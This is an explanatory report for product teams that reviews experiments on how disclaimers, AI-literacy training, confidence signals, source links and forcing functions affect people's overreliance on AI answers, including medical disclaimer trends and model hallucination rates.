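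Participants also saw the disclaimer only a few times, in a session that typically lasted about ten minutes. Bo and colleagues warn that alarm fatigue could weaken the effect with longer use, and suggest that a disclaimer may work best for new or occasional users.

The other two interventions made people rely less on advice in general. On the logic questions, people followed wrong advice significantly less often. They also tended to follow right advice less often, but that drop could be due to chance. The drop in following good advice was clearer with the jars, where the share of people who moved at all towards it fell from 91 to 67 percent when they had to do the final calculation themselves.

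Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the tool is right. Suppose the changes in the bottom row of the table are real, and a user starts out disagreeing with 100 answers, 90 of them right. Leaving the answers unstated would lead the user to accept about two fewer wrong answers, but also about seven fewer right ones. That is a poor trade-off for someone looking up spreadsheet formulas, but it could be a good one for someone looking up drug doses, where a wrong answer can do far more harm than a delay.

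### When reminders helped

The strongest evidence in favour of warnings comes from a University of Deusto project in Spain. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked people to play doctors and classify images of invented tissue samples as positive or negative, depending on whether they had more dark cells or more light ones. A simulated AI labelled each of 60 samples and always mislabelled one type, which appeared ten times. People then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

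In the first experiment, with 175 students, the warned group read that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong. In the second and third, with 198 and 243 people, the warned groups read a more general statement that AI systems "are not infallible". The table gives the share of mistakes people made on the type of sample the AI got wrong.

| | Not warned | Warned | Never had the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
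| First experiment, AI on | 29% | 13% | – |
| Second experiment, AI on | 30% | 17% | – |
| Third experiment, AI on | 35% | 32% | 4% |
| Third experiment, AI off | 24% | 15% | 6% |

The warnings roughly halved the mistakes in the first two experiments. The third experiment used the same warning and task as the second, but the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. Both the warned and unwarned groups did far worse than people who worked alone.

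After the researchers switched the AI off, the unwarned group still made significantly more mistakes than people who had never used it, while the warned group did not. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning stopped people from picking up the AI's pattern of mistakes. That is plausible, but the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not statistically significant.

Another group in the first experiment read that 80 percent of the recommendations were correct, a more flattering way of saying that 20 percent were wrong. They made mistakes on 20 percent of the affected samples, a rate not reliably different from that of either other group. Vicente and Matute recommend that companies state the error rate rather than the accuracy. The advice is sensible and costs nothing to follow, but their evidence for it is thin.

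The task probably explains much of the difference from the other experiments. People had shown in a practice round that they could classify the samples themselves, so the warning only had to get them to look, whereas looking harder at a difficult logic question doesn't reveal the answer. They could also see the answer for themselves if they ignored the AI when it was right, so the experiments could hardly have detected harm from underreliance. The warning also appeared on its own screen just before the task, where it was harder to miss than a line at the edge of a chat window.

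Warnings can fail even when the visual task is easy. TRR 318, a research centre at Paderborn University, describes experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified geometric shapes with advice from an AI that got worse over time. Telling people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it. Vicente and Matute say they can't be certain why a warning works in one setting and not in another.

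### Teaching people how AI fails

A lesson can explain much more than a one-line warning, including what errors to look for and how to check for them. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short lesson with 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Half read a brief introduction to ChatGPT. The others spent about four minutes reading a longer text that also explained how it works, where it fails and how to use it well. All the students then solved eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers beside them, four of which were wrong.

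Students who had read the longer text accepted 48.7 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9 percent for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rejected 36.8 percent of the right answers, compared with 19.1 percent for the others, a statistically significant difference. The lesson seems to have made them more suspicious without making them better at spotting errors.

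The experiment had too few students, however, to show much about overreliance. The results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13, so the paper's title is more definite than its evidence. Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce overreliance, though neither used a chatbot like ChatGPT.

In the Estonian experiment, students who read the lesson relied on ChatGPT less, if anything. The experiment therefore doesn't support the idea that a false sense of understanding makes people rely on AI more, though Ibrahim and colleagues cite it as evidence for that.

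A longer session that included practice worked better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 French pupils, most aged 13 to 15, of whom 76 had attended a two-hour workshop. The workshop taught them how language models produce text and why they fail. They then practised on tasks unrelated to the later test, predicting whether a request would get a useful answer, trying it, judging the result and revising the request.

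Two days later, all the pupils used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested request to the chatbot, and half of these requests left out important information. When pupils used one of the poor requests, those who had attended the workshop asked a follow-up question 59.2 percent of the time, compared with 27.9 percent for the others. The workshop pupils were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answer was correct.

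The workshop seems to have made pupils better at wording requests as well as more suspicious of the AI's answers. Untrained pupils who replaced a good request with their own tended to get worse results, while trained pupils could reword it without making the results worse. But the gain in final scores was modest, from 10.3 to 11.4 out of 20.

Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable rather than assigning pupils at random, so the groups may have differed in ability from the start. They also tested mainly how pupils dealt with incomplete answers. The workshop did not cover checking a confident false statement against another source. Nobody knows whether the habits lasted beyond two days.

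More hours of training may not be enough. Even after a 20-hour course, the doctors in the Pakistani trial scored lower when they were given flawed advice, though the trial had no untrained group and so can't show how much the course helped. Overconfidence is another difficulty. In research covered by Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, people who knew more about AI overestimated their own performance with ChatGPT by more than novices did.

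Training therefore makes most sense where an employer can give people time to practise on errors from the tool they use. It can't fix a feature for the general public, such as AI answers above search results, because the people who see it haven't signed up for training.

### Fewer disclaimers in medical answers

Some warnings appear in the answer itself. In medicine, explicit statements that the model is not a medical professional or is not qualified to give medical advice have nearly disappeared. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 health questions to models from five companies, three times each, and checked the answers for these statements.

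Such statements appeared in 26.3 percent of answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model tested, compared with 12.4 percent from models released in 2023, 7.5 percent from those released in 2024 and 0.97 percent from those released in 2025. Sharma and colleagues tested all the models in early 2025.

Even before the decline, that model's disclaimers also varied widely by topic. They appeared in 80.7 percent of its answers on mental health but only 0.3 percent of those on drug safety and interactions.

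Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall in the share of answers about medical images that included a disclaimer, from 19.6 percent for 2023's models to 1.05 percent for 2025's. The 2025 figure seems inconsistent with their breakdown, in which Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash included a disclaimer in 68.8 percent of its answers about chest X-rays. The rates they list for the four 2025 models average about 10 percent.

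The decline in disclaimers looks less alarming given that the earlier study did not count advice to consult a doctor, which is arguably more useful to a patient than a statement about what the chatbot is. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) did count it in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*. They sent 227 questions from real patients to four models in July 2025, and 97 percent of the 908 answers indicated that the person should consult a medical professional. Grok 3, which included no disclaimers in the earlier study, clearly told people to see a doctor in 89 percent of its answers. The two studies used different questions, but the contrast is large enough to matter.

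Other tests suggest that how often chatbots include disclaimers depends heavily on the question. Sharma and colleagues found that GPT-4o's disclaimers on chest X-rays had become rare by late 2024, but *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* reports disclaimers in 96.9 percent of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet included a disclaimer in every answer to written questions about back pain. Several leading models, including Claude, gave none when the question came with an image, though each model was tested on only five image questions. The 1 percent figure fairly summarizes one test, but it is a poor estimate of how often chatbots urge caution about health.

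### Should products keep a blanket warning?

The best reason to drop blanket warnings is that they don't help people tell dangerous answers from safe ones. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* examined answers about ten invented eye emergencies and found that how often DeepSeek R1 included a disclaimer had almost no relation to how often its answers were potentially harmful.

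A blanket warning can also put people off a good tool. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment in which an explicit warning about bias made people less likely to trust a model that was fair. A company that has added a warning may also feel that it has dealt with the problem, which Ibrahim and colleagues call "a false sense of protection".

Warnings may still help people who are using a chatbot for the first time and don't know that it can invent facts. They may take the absence of a warning as reassurance. Sharma and colleagues found that models that read medical images more accurately tended to include fewer disclaimers. Greater accuracy doesn't necessarily make warnings less useful, because users get less practice at catching errors when they are rare. Companies may also have legal reasons to keep disclaimers, though it's unclear whether disclaimers protect them in court.

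A short notice for new users is worth keeping because it takes them almost no effort to read. But a team should not rely on it to prevent errors, and should put more effort into warnings that apply to the particular answer. Sharma and colleagues likewise want medical disclaimers to adapt to the seriousness of the case, although they also want one in every medical answer. Unlike "I am not a doctor", a warning such as "A headache this sudden can be an emergency, so call an ambulance now" tells a frightened person what to do.

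Advice to see a doctor can also become a blanket warning. All four models that Reis and colleagues tested gave more urgent advice in more urgent cases. But about a third of the questions described symptoms that could wait or be treated at home, and three of the four models still recommended seeing a medical professional in most of those cases. Someone who gets that advice for every sore throat may ignore it when the symptoms are serious.

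## Do confidence signals and source links help people catch errors?

Confidence signals and source links can vary from one answer to the next, unlike a blanket warning. A *confidence signal* shows how likely an answer is to be right, through a number, a colour or a phrase such as "I'm not sure". A *source link* leads to a page where the reader can check the answer. Both have helped people catch errors in experiments, mostly when the confidence signal pointed to the actual error or the linked page contained the right answer.

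### How to measure calibration

The usual measure of calibration is *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort a set of answers into groups, called bins, by confidence. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of answers that were right. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |confidence − accuracy|

*N* is the total number of answers, *n* is the number in a bin, and the sum runs over all bins. The vertical bars mean that only the size of a gap counts, not its direction.

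Suppose a tax assistant gives 100 answers and attaches a confidence figure to each.

| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 20% | 30% | 10 points | 0.2 × 10 = 2 |
| Middle | 30 | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 0.3 × 10 = 3 |
| High | 50 | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 0.5 × 20 = 10 |

The expected calibration error is 15 percentage points, where zero would be perfect. Most of it comes from the highest-confidence bin, where it matters most. A user who believes the 90 percent figure expects 5 wrong answers out of 50 but gets 15.

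But a low ECE doesn't mean that confidence scores help users find errors. This assistant gets 56 of its 100 answers right, so it could attach "56 percent" to every answer and have an ECE of zero, yet users couldn't tell from the scores which answers to check. Researchers therefore also measure *discrimination* by comparing every right answer with every wrong one and counting how often the right answer has the higher confidence. A result of 50 percent is no better than chance.

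### What readers infer from the wording

A language model computes probabilities as it writes, so developers can often extract a confidence figure that the product never displays. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared these figures with the confidence readers inferred from the text. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model gave to the option it chose. For trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true, and used the probability it gave to "true". To measure readers' confidence, they asked 122 people to read the model's explanations and estimate the chance that each answer was right.

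The models' hidden confidence figures were much better calibrated than readers' estimates. On the multiple-choice questions, readers mostly erred by overestimating the answers' accuracy. The hidden figures were also better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. They were higher for the right answer in 75 to 78 percent of comparisons, depending on the model, versus only 59 to 60 percent for readers' estimates. Almost none of the models' useful information about which answers to doubt reached readers.

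Steyvers and colleagues chose questions on which the models' confidence ranged from low to high, and the models got only 50 to 63 percent of them right. Readers would look less overconfident with a more accurate tool. The models are also old now (GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o).

In a second experiment, 179 people saw answers that differed in length and in how sure they sounded. People were more confident in answers that sounded surer, and their confidence fell when an explanation began with "I am not sure". Longer explanations also made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations typically ran to 115 words and its short ones to 34. A team that makes its assistant explain more may therefore increase users' trust without justification.

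The obvious remedy is to match the wording of an answer to the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings where the two already matched. In those ratings, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, though nobody in the experiment used a tool that worked this way. The matched wording also didn't improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Most of them didn't know enough about the subject to find a better answer, even when they could recognise that the model's was doubtful.

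### "I'm not sure, but"

People did give better answers in an experiment that let them look things up. Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions in *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024). Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot. It was wrong on four questions. Some participants saw half of the answers begin with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", while others saw half begin with an impersonal version such as "It's not clear, but".

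| | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedging | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with "It's not clear, but" | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person version made a statistically significant difference. That is a large gain from a few words, especially because the researchers had added the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

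Hedging probably worked by prompting people to check. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet themselves for 34.1 percent of the hedged answers and 23.0 percent of the unhedged ones. A search tends to expose a wrong answer and confirm a right one, so even a random reminder can help. When the AI was wrong, people in this group answered correctly 52.0 percent of the time if it hedged and 43.6 percent if it didn't. When it was right, hedging lowered their accuracy by only about three percentage points.

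People would probably learn to ignore random hedges, since hedged answers are right as often as the rest. First-person hedges also made people less inclined to use the system, which matters for a product that is usually right. People with no AI were the most accurate and the fastest, so the hedge did little more than offset the harm of having the AI. However, this AI was wrong half the time, which is unusually often.

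### Colour on doubtful numbers

A hedge at the start of an answer doesn't show which part to check. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tried marking individual numbers instead. Their participants had to decide which of two cars had more cargo space relative to its length.

A first experiment with 90 participants showed why users needed some signal. People with an AI search tool took about 1.6 minutes per comparison, half as long as people with a traditional search engine, and were just as accurate on easy comparisons. The last comparison involved a car whose cargo space the model tended to get wrong. Only 47 percent of the AI tool's users chose correctly on it, compared with 93 percent of the search engine's users. Both groups rated their results as about equally reliable.

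In the second experiment, all 120 participants had an AI tool. One group saw plain text. A second group saw numbers highlighted in red if the model had given them a probability of 50 percent or less, and a third group also saw the remaining numbers in green. On the hard comparison, 26 percent of the plain-text group chose the right car, compared with 53 percent of the group that saw only red and 58 percent of the group that saw both colours.

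The colour highlighting led people to follow up when the comparison was hard. Among people who began by asking the tool to compare the two cars directly, 15 of 31 with highlighting followed up on the hard comparison, and 5 of 24 did so on an easier one. With plain text, only 2 of 19 followed up on either.

Spatharioti and colleagues set up favourable conditions for catching errors. They gave the model the correct measurements for every question except the first one on the hard comparison, so the errors tended to be the numbers in red, and asking again usually produced the right number. Even with this help, more than 40 percent of people chose the wrong car. In an ordinary product, the same model might repeat its mistake when asked again.

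Bo and colleagues had less success when they highlighted doubtful words in advice on logic questions, perhaps because people can't look up the flaw in an argument the way they can look up a fact like a car's cargo space.

### What links do to trust

A source link lets people check an answer without relying on the model's own probabilities. The largest experiment on links is *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025). In spring 2024, 4,927 US adults each read answers to nine search questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Everyone saw the same text, taken from Google's AI Overviews, but the presentation differed. Participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and the average of these ratings formed a trust score from 1 to 7. They also rated how willing they would be to share the answer with a friend.

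| Change in presentation | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search result instead of an AI answer | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| AI answer with links instead of without | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| One bad link instead of all good links | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| AI answer with confidence colours instead of without | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Orange only instead of orange and green | −0.34 | −0.49 |
| Low instead of high "found this helpful" score | −0.21 | −0.29 |

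People trusted the same text very slightly less, and were less willing to share it, when they believed an AI had written it. In one check, the researchers randomly reshuffled people among the groups to see how often chance alone would produce gaps of that size. The drop in willingness to share passed this check but the drop in trust did not, so this is weak evidence that an "AI" label makes people more careful.

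Links raised trust by about a tenth of a point, and by more among people without a college degree. Making one of the links bad had no measurable effect. Li and Aral looked for signs that people had noticed the bad link and found none, although people who saw links spent about six seconds longer on each page. But the bad links were less extreme than the paper's summary suggests. In each altered answer, the researchers replaced only one link, either with a broken link or with one to an irrelevant page. A reader could have opened a different link and found nothing wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how people react when every source is made up.

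Li and Aral showed people either both confidence colours or only orange, which marked low confidence. Nobody saw green, the high-confidence colour, on its own, so their conclusion that highlighting reduces trust whether confidence is high or low needs a closer look. Orange alone lowered trust by 0.34 points more than both colours together did. If each version appeared about half the time, showing both colours left trust almost unchanged, and nearly all of the average drop came from orange alone.

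That drop may have been reasonable. The researchers coloured statements orange when they had found conflicting evidence online, and people arguably should trust those statements less. The experiment measured trust, not reliance, so it can't show whether the colours helped anyone judge the answers. Discouragingly, people who saw the colours spent about five seconds less on each page, so they don't seem to have taken the colours as a reason to look harder.

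The helpfulness score was randomly generated. Some people read that between 65 and 95 percent of users had found information on the topic helpful, and others that only 5 to 35 percent had. The score affected trust more than twice as much as the links did.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 participants each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate the answers, which came with zero, one or five linked citations. Citations raised trust, but five raised it no more than one did. Some participants saw citations taken at random from other people's questions. People trusted these answers less than answers with relevant citations, so some must have noticed that something was wrong.

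According to the paper's abstract, even random citations raised trust, but the article's direct comparison covers only random citations that people had checked. Answers with these checked citations averaged 7.55 out of 10 for trust, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations. This is consistent with bad citations reassuring people only until they check them.

### When links caught errors

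In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured how much people relied on an AI's answers as well as what they thought of them. They gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An AI called Theta answered each one, and half of its answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither.

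| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The top row looks odd because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible. Adding links to a bare answer led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Adding an explanation led them to accept more answers, both right and wrong. Most chatbots give an explanation whether or not they give links, so the bottom row is closest to an ordinary product. In that row, people accepted wrong answers about as often as they did with no help.

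These links were unusually good. Kim and colleagues checked that the pages were real and relevant and found that they tended to be accurate. When the AI was wrong, people who opened at least one link answered correctly 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who had links but didn't open any. Most of the time, people who had opened a link still ended up with the AI's wrong answer. People also chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful and would have done better anyway.

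Three of Theta's wrong explanations contradicted themselves, so the errors could be spotted without a link. The one about Brazil answered yes, then gave the country's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which is roughly half. People accepted these self-contradictory answers 69.7 percent of the time, compared with 83.3 percent for wrong answers with consistent explanations.

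### Few people open the links

The two largest experiments on links seem to disagree. In one, links made people trust answers regardless of quality, and in the other, they helped people reject wrong answers. Both results can hold because people who open a good link may find the error, while those who only see the link may take it as a sign that the answer has support. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding links to a wrong answer raised people's average confidence in what they had chosen from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale. People opened a link for fewer than three in ten of those answers, so most of those who became more confident had probably not read anything new.

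The overall effect of links therefore depends on how many people open them. Suppose 80 out of 100 readers would accept a certain wrong answer without links. With links, suppose 63 in 100 of those who open one accept it, as do 82 in 100 of those who don't. If a quarter of readers open a link, about 77 in 100 accept the wrong answer, so the links help. If 1 percent do, about 82 in 100 accept it, so the links do slight harm. The two effects cancel out when about one reader in ten opens a link.

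The figure of 82 is an assumption. In the experiment with Theta, people who didn't open the links accepted wrong answers no more often than people who had no links. The evidence that unopened links reassure people comes from ratings of trust and confidence, and nobody has shown that this reassurance leads them to accept more errors.

Outside experiments, people rarely click the source links in AI summaries. In 2025, the Pew Research Center published *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, based on the browsing of 900 US adults. They clicked a link inside the AI summary in about 1 percent of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8 percent of those visits, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without a summary. Searches that produce a summary differ from those that don't, so the summary may not explain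 the whole gap.

| | What counted as checking | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, Google searches | Clicking a link in the AI summary | 1% of visits |
| Ding and colleagues, people's own questions | Moving the mouse over a citation | 10% of answers |
| Kim and colleagues, factual questions | Clicking a link | 22–28% of answers |
| Kim and colleagues, medical questions | Clicking a link | 31–35% of answers |

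Participants in the last two experiments had a question to answer and knew researchers would see the result, which probably explains why they checked more. Even so, 189 of the 308 people in the Theta experiment never opened a link. In the more recent experiment by Yazan and colleagues, about two thirds of participants opened at least one ordinary website, but they could search for anything they liked.

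In the medical experiment, people said they had based 64 to 72 percent of their answers on reading the linked sources, but they had clicked a link for only about half as many. Some may have counted reading the list of links as reading the sources. One participant said that if a link's title matched the AI's answer, "I assumed it was the right answer".

Most searches don't need a second source, so an unopened link isn't always a failure. Someone who wants to know the year a film came out loses little by being wrong. But the 1 percent figure is a problem for companies that point to their links as the safeguard against wrong answers, as OpenAI and Google did when reporters found errors in their products.

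### Links that don't support the answer

Opening a link helps only if the page is relevant to the claim. Some products search first and have the model write from the pages they find, though the model may still add something that none of the pages contain. Others write the answer first and then search for pages that resemble it, so the linked pages play no part in the answer. Ding and colleagues produced their relevant citations this second way.

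The AI company Oumi analysed Google's AI Overviews for *The New York Times* in 2026 and found that 91 percent of the answers were correct. But the linked pages did not support 56 percent of those correct answers.

Of 100 such answers, 9 would be wrong, about 40 would be right and supported by the links, and about 51 would be right but unsupported. A reader who accepted only what the linked pages confirmed would reject about 51 right answers to avoid at most 9 wrong ones. Someone who opens several links, fails to find the claim and later learns the answer was right could sensibly conclude that checking is a waste of time. When answers are usually right but the links are poor, people learn to stop checking, and then they have no protection against the wrong answers.

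The 56 percent is much higher than the one in nine unsupported claims that Petrova reported for the same feature, but the two tests may count different things. If one claim in nine lacks support and an answer makes seven claims, the chance that at least one lacks support is 1 − (8/9)⁷, or about 56 percent. The match depends on choosing seven claims, but the example shows how a modest error rate per claim can become a high one per answer.

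### Models that guess

The simplest confidence signal is for a model to decline to answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tests how often models do this when they should. Its "hallucination rate" takes the factual questions that a model failed to answer correctly and gives the share that it answered wrongly instead of declining.

| Model | Company | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
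| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

The first figure comes from Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) and the others from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). All four are recent models from leading companies, but the highest rate is about 15 times the lowest.

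A model can have a low rate of wrong guesses and still answer few questions correctly. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrong on 59 percent of the other 20. It gives about 12 wrong answers and declines 8 times. Another answers 40 correctly and guesses wrong on 4 percent of the other 60, so it gives about 2 wrong answers and declines 58 times. The second model suits someone checking drug interactions, while a quiz writer who will verify every answer may prefer the first.

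The rates matter for product teams because the same design can help users with one model and mislead them with another. If a model nearly always declines when it has no good answer, users can reasonably take a plain answer as a sign of confidence. They will accept many errors if they do the same with a model that guesses more than half the time. Companies often replace the model behind a feature without changing how it looks, so people may keep treating a plain answer as a sign of confidence after the model has changed.

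### What makes a signal useful

A signal works best when it points to the specific claim that may be wrong. The red highlighting on a car's cargo space showed people which number to look up, whereas a hedge at the top of a long answer leaves them to guess. Links can be just as precise. If a shop's assistant tells customers they have 30 days to return an item, it could display the relevant sentence from the returns policy beside the answer. Few customers would find the rule if the link went to the shop's home page.

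The team also has to test the confidence signal in the form users see. A model's internal probabilities may be well calibrated while the sentences built from them are not, because readers respond to length and tone as well as to words like "probably". If the assistant labels some answers "confirmed", an expert can check a sample of those and a sample of the rest. If both groups are right equally often, the team should remove the label. It should also repeat the test whenever the model changes.

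A confidence signal can be useful even if it misses some errors. Suppose a tool answers 100 questions, gets 90 right, and flags 15 answers, including 6 of the 10 wrong ones. A user who checks only the flagged answers finds 6 errors with 15 checks. Finding all 10 would take 100 checks, which hardly anyone would do. The 85 unflagged answers still contain 4 errors, so the tool shouldn't present them as verified.

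Those 15 checks also have to be quick. People who saw a red number in the car experiment could ask again in a few seconds, and about half of those who had started with a direct comparison did. Opening a web page, finding the right paragraph and comparing it with the answer takes longer, and the Pew figures suggest that almost nobody does this when searching. Showing the supporting sentence next to the claim removes most of that work. It also means the product has to find such a sentence, and if it can't, the team has a good reason not to show the claim.

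## When should a product make people stop and check?

Confidence signals and source links leave users to decide whether to check an output, and many don't check. A forcing function adds a step that users must complete before they can see or accept an output. Medicine used such steps long before AI products did. For example, a checklist or a diagnostic "time-out" makes a doctor consider other explanations before acting on the obvious one. An AI product can ask users for their own answer first, delay the AI's answer, or ask them to judge an assumption behind that answer.

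The extra step takes time whether the output is right or wrong, so it has to catch enough errors to justify the interruption.

### Thinking before seeing the AI's answer

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied forcing functions from medicine to AI advice. In the study, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that had a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them. On a quarter of the questions, it misidentified the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

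Some people saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, which made them click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first and then decide whether to change it. A comparison group had no AI. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | All questions | Questions the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
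| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI suggestion straight away | 56% | 8% |
| AI suggestion with a forcing function | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing functions more than tripled the share of right answers. They also cut the share of people who followed the wrong suggestion from 64 to 48 percent. People still did much worse on those questions than they would have without the AI.

The overall score hardly changed, so the forcing functions probably led people to miss some right answers when the AI was correct. The averages imply that in those cases, about 67 percent of people with a forcing function picked the right ingredient, compared with about 72 percent of those who saw the suggestion straight away. If those rates held for an AI that was right 95 percent of the time, the forcing functions would lower the overall score from about 69 to 65 percent. A product team should therefore be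 more reluctant to add such a step to an accurate tool, unless the remaining errors are very serious.

The paper's detailed results support a weaker claim than its summary, which says that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who liked or trusted their version more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, but this may reflect differences between the people more than differences between the designs. On average, people rated their wish to use the system often at 3.62 out of 5 with a forcing function and 3.78 without one, a difference that could be due to chance. They did find the forcing designs more complex. The three forcing designs did not differ reliably in results or ratings, so the experiment doesn't show which one a team should choose.

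Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing functions may mostly help people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, those people's accuracy on the full task, which included finding the best replacement, rose from 2 to 11 percent. Everyone else went from 3 to 6 percent, which could be chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient to remove, so the evidence for a widening gap between the groups is mixed.

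The task limits which designs a team can use. Asking a doctor for a diagnosis before showing the AI's takes a few seconds and keeps the doctor's judgment separate. But an AI email feature is meant to save people from writing the draft themselves, so asking them to write one first would defeat its purpose.

### What a delay costs

A delay is easy to add to almost any feature, but people are poor judges of when an AI tool is worth waiting for. In *To Use or Not to Use*, Qiao, Vermeulen and colleagues (2025) had 508 people colour in grids of 225 numbered squares. Each person did one grid by hand and one with a simulated AI tool. The tool filled in the squares after a wait of 0 to 210 seconds, with an error rate of 0 to 75 percent, and people knew both figures. They had to correct every error before they could finish.

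The researchers then asked how long each person would wait for a tool with a given error rate, and how many errors they would accept from a tool with a given wait. Because the aim was to finish as fast as possible, someone who needs 180 seconds to do the grid by hand and 50 seconds to fix the tool's errors should accept any wait shorter than 130 seconds. In the paper's worked example, the person was willing to wait only 45 seconds.

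People chose well when the tool was both fast and accurate, or both slow and error-prone. When the wait and the error rate were both moderate, they tended to do the work themselves even though the tool would have been faster. They overused tools that were fast but made many errors, and tools that were accurate but slow. Overreliance here meant losing time, since nobody could leave an error in the finished grid.

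Two thirds of participants said they had estimated the times involved, yet they chose about as well as everyone else. Participants agreed to wait too long for a very bad tool and accepted too few errors from an instant one. The questions may explain part of this pattern, because a person who gives a middling number to every question would make both mistakes.

A deliberate delay could therefore drive people away from a tool that would have helped them. Qiao and colleagues recommend letting the AI work in the background while the user does something else. That is good advice for saving time, but it defeats the purpose of a delay used as a forcing function, which is to make people think about the problem. People in the meal experiment had the photograph in front of them while they waited, whereas an employee who spends the 30 seconds reading messages has not thought about the problem.

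### Questioning the AI's plan

In longer tasks, people can also stop to check the AI's plan. Many AI tools now show this list of proposed steps before or alongside the finished work. The plan is shorter than the result, so a user might spot a misunderstanding there more easily. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested what a product should ask people about the plan.

The researchers gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft that GPT-4o had produced in advance. The first task, a short library notice, was a warm-up. The others were analysing product reviews, arguing a policy position, tidying the minutes of a council meeting and summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a deliberate fault, which carried over into the draft. One had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step and one included irrelevant steps.

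People rated how ready the work was, completed the step for their group, then rated it again and wrote feedback. The groups had different things to do in between:

- The control group clicked a button marked "Proceed".
- The *assumptions* group picked at least one step of the plan and identified what the AI had taken for granted there, from a short list or in their own words.
- The *what-if* group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed.
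- A fourth group answered the assumptions question and then the what-if question.

Ghosh and colleagues counted a person as overrelying when their feedback accepted faulty work. People asked to check assumptions did this least and people asked to imagine failures did it most, a statistically significant difference. But in the main comparison, those who checked assumptions did not do significantly better than people who only clicked "Proceed". The safest conclusion is that checking assumptions worked better than imagining failures, and may have worked better than no check.

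An analysis in the paper's appendix adjusts for differences between people and tasks, but its results are the reverse of the main results. It puts accuracy at 33 percent for the assumptions group and 52 percent for the control group, and it makes the faulty tasks look easier than the faultless ones. Both reversals would make sense if the analysis had counted mistakes instead of correct judgments. Accuracy would then be 67 and 48 percent, and the ranking of all four groups would match the main results. The paper describes the two analyses as consistent without explaining the reversal, so the appendix doesn't establish whether the assumptions question works better than no question.

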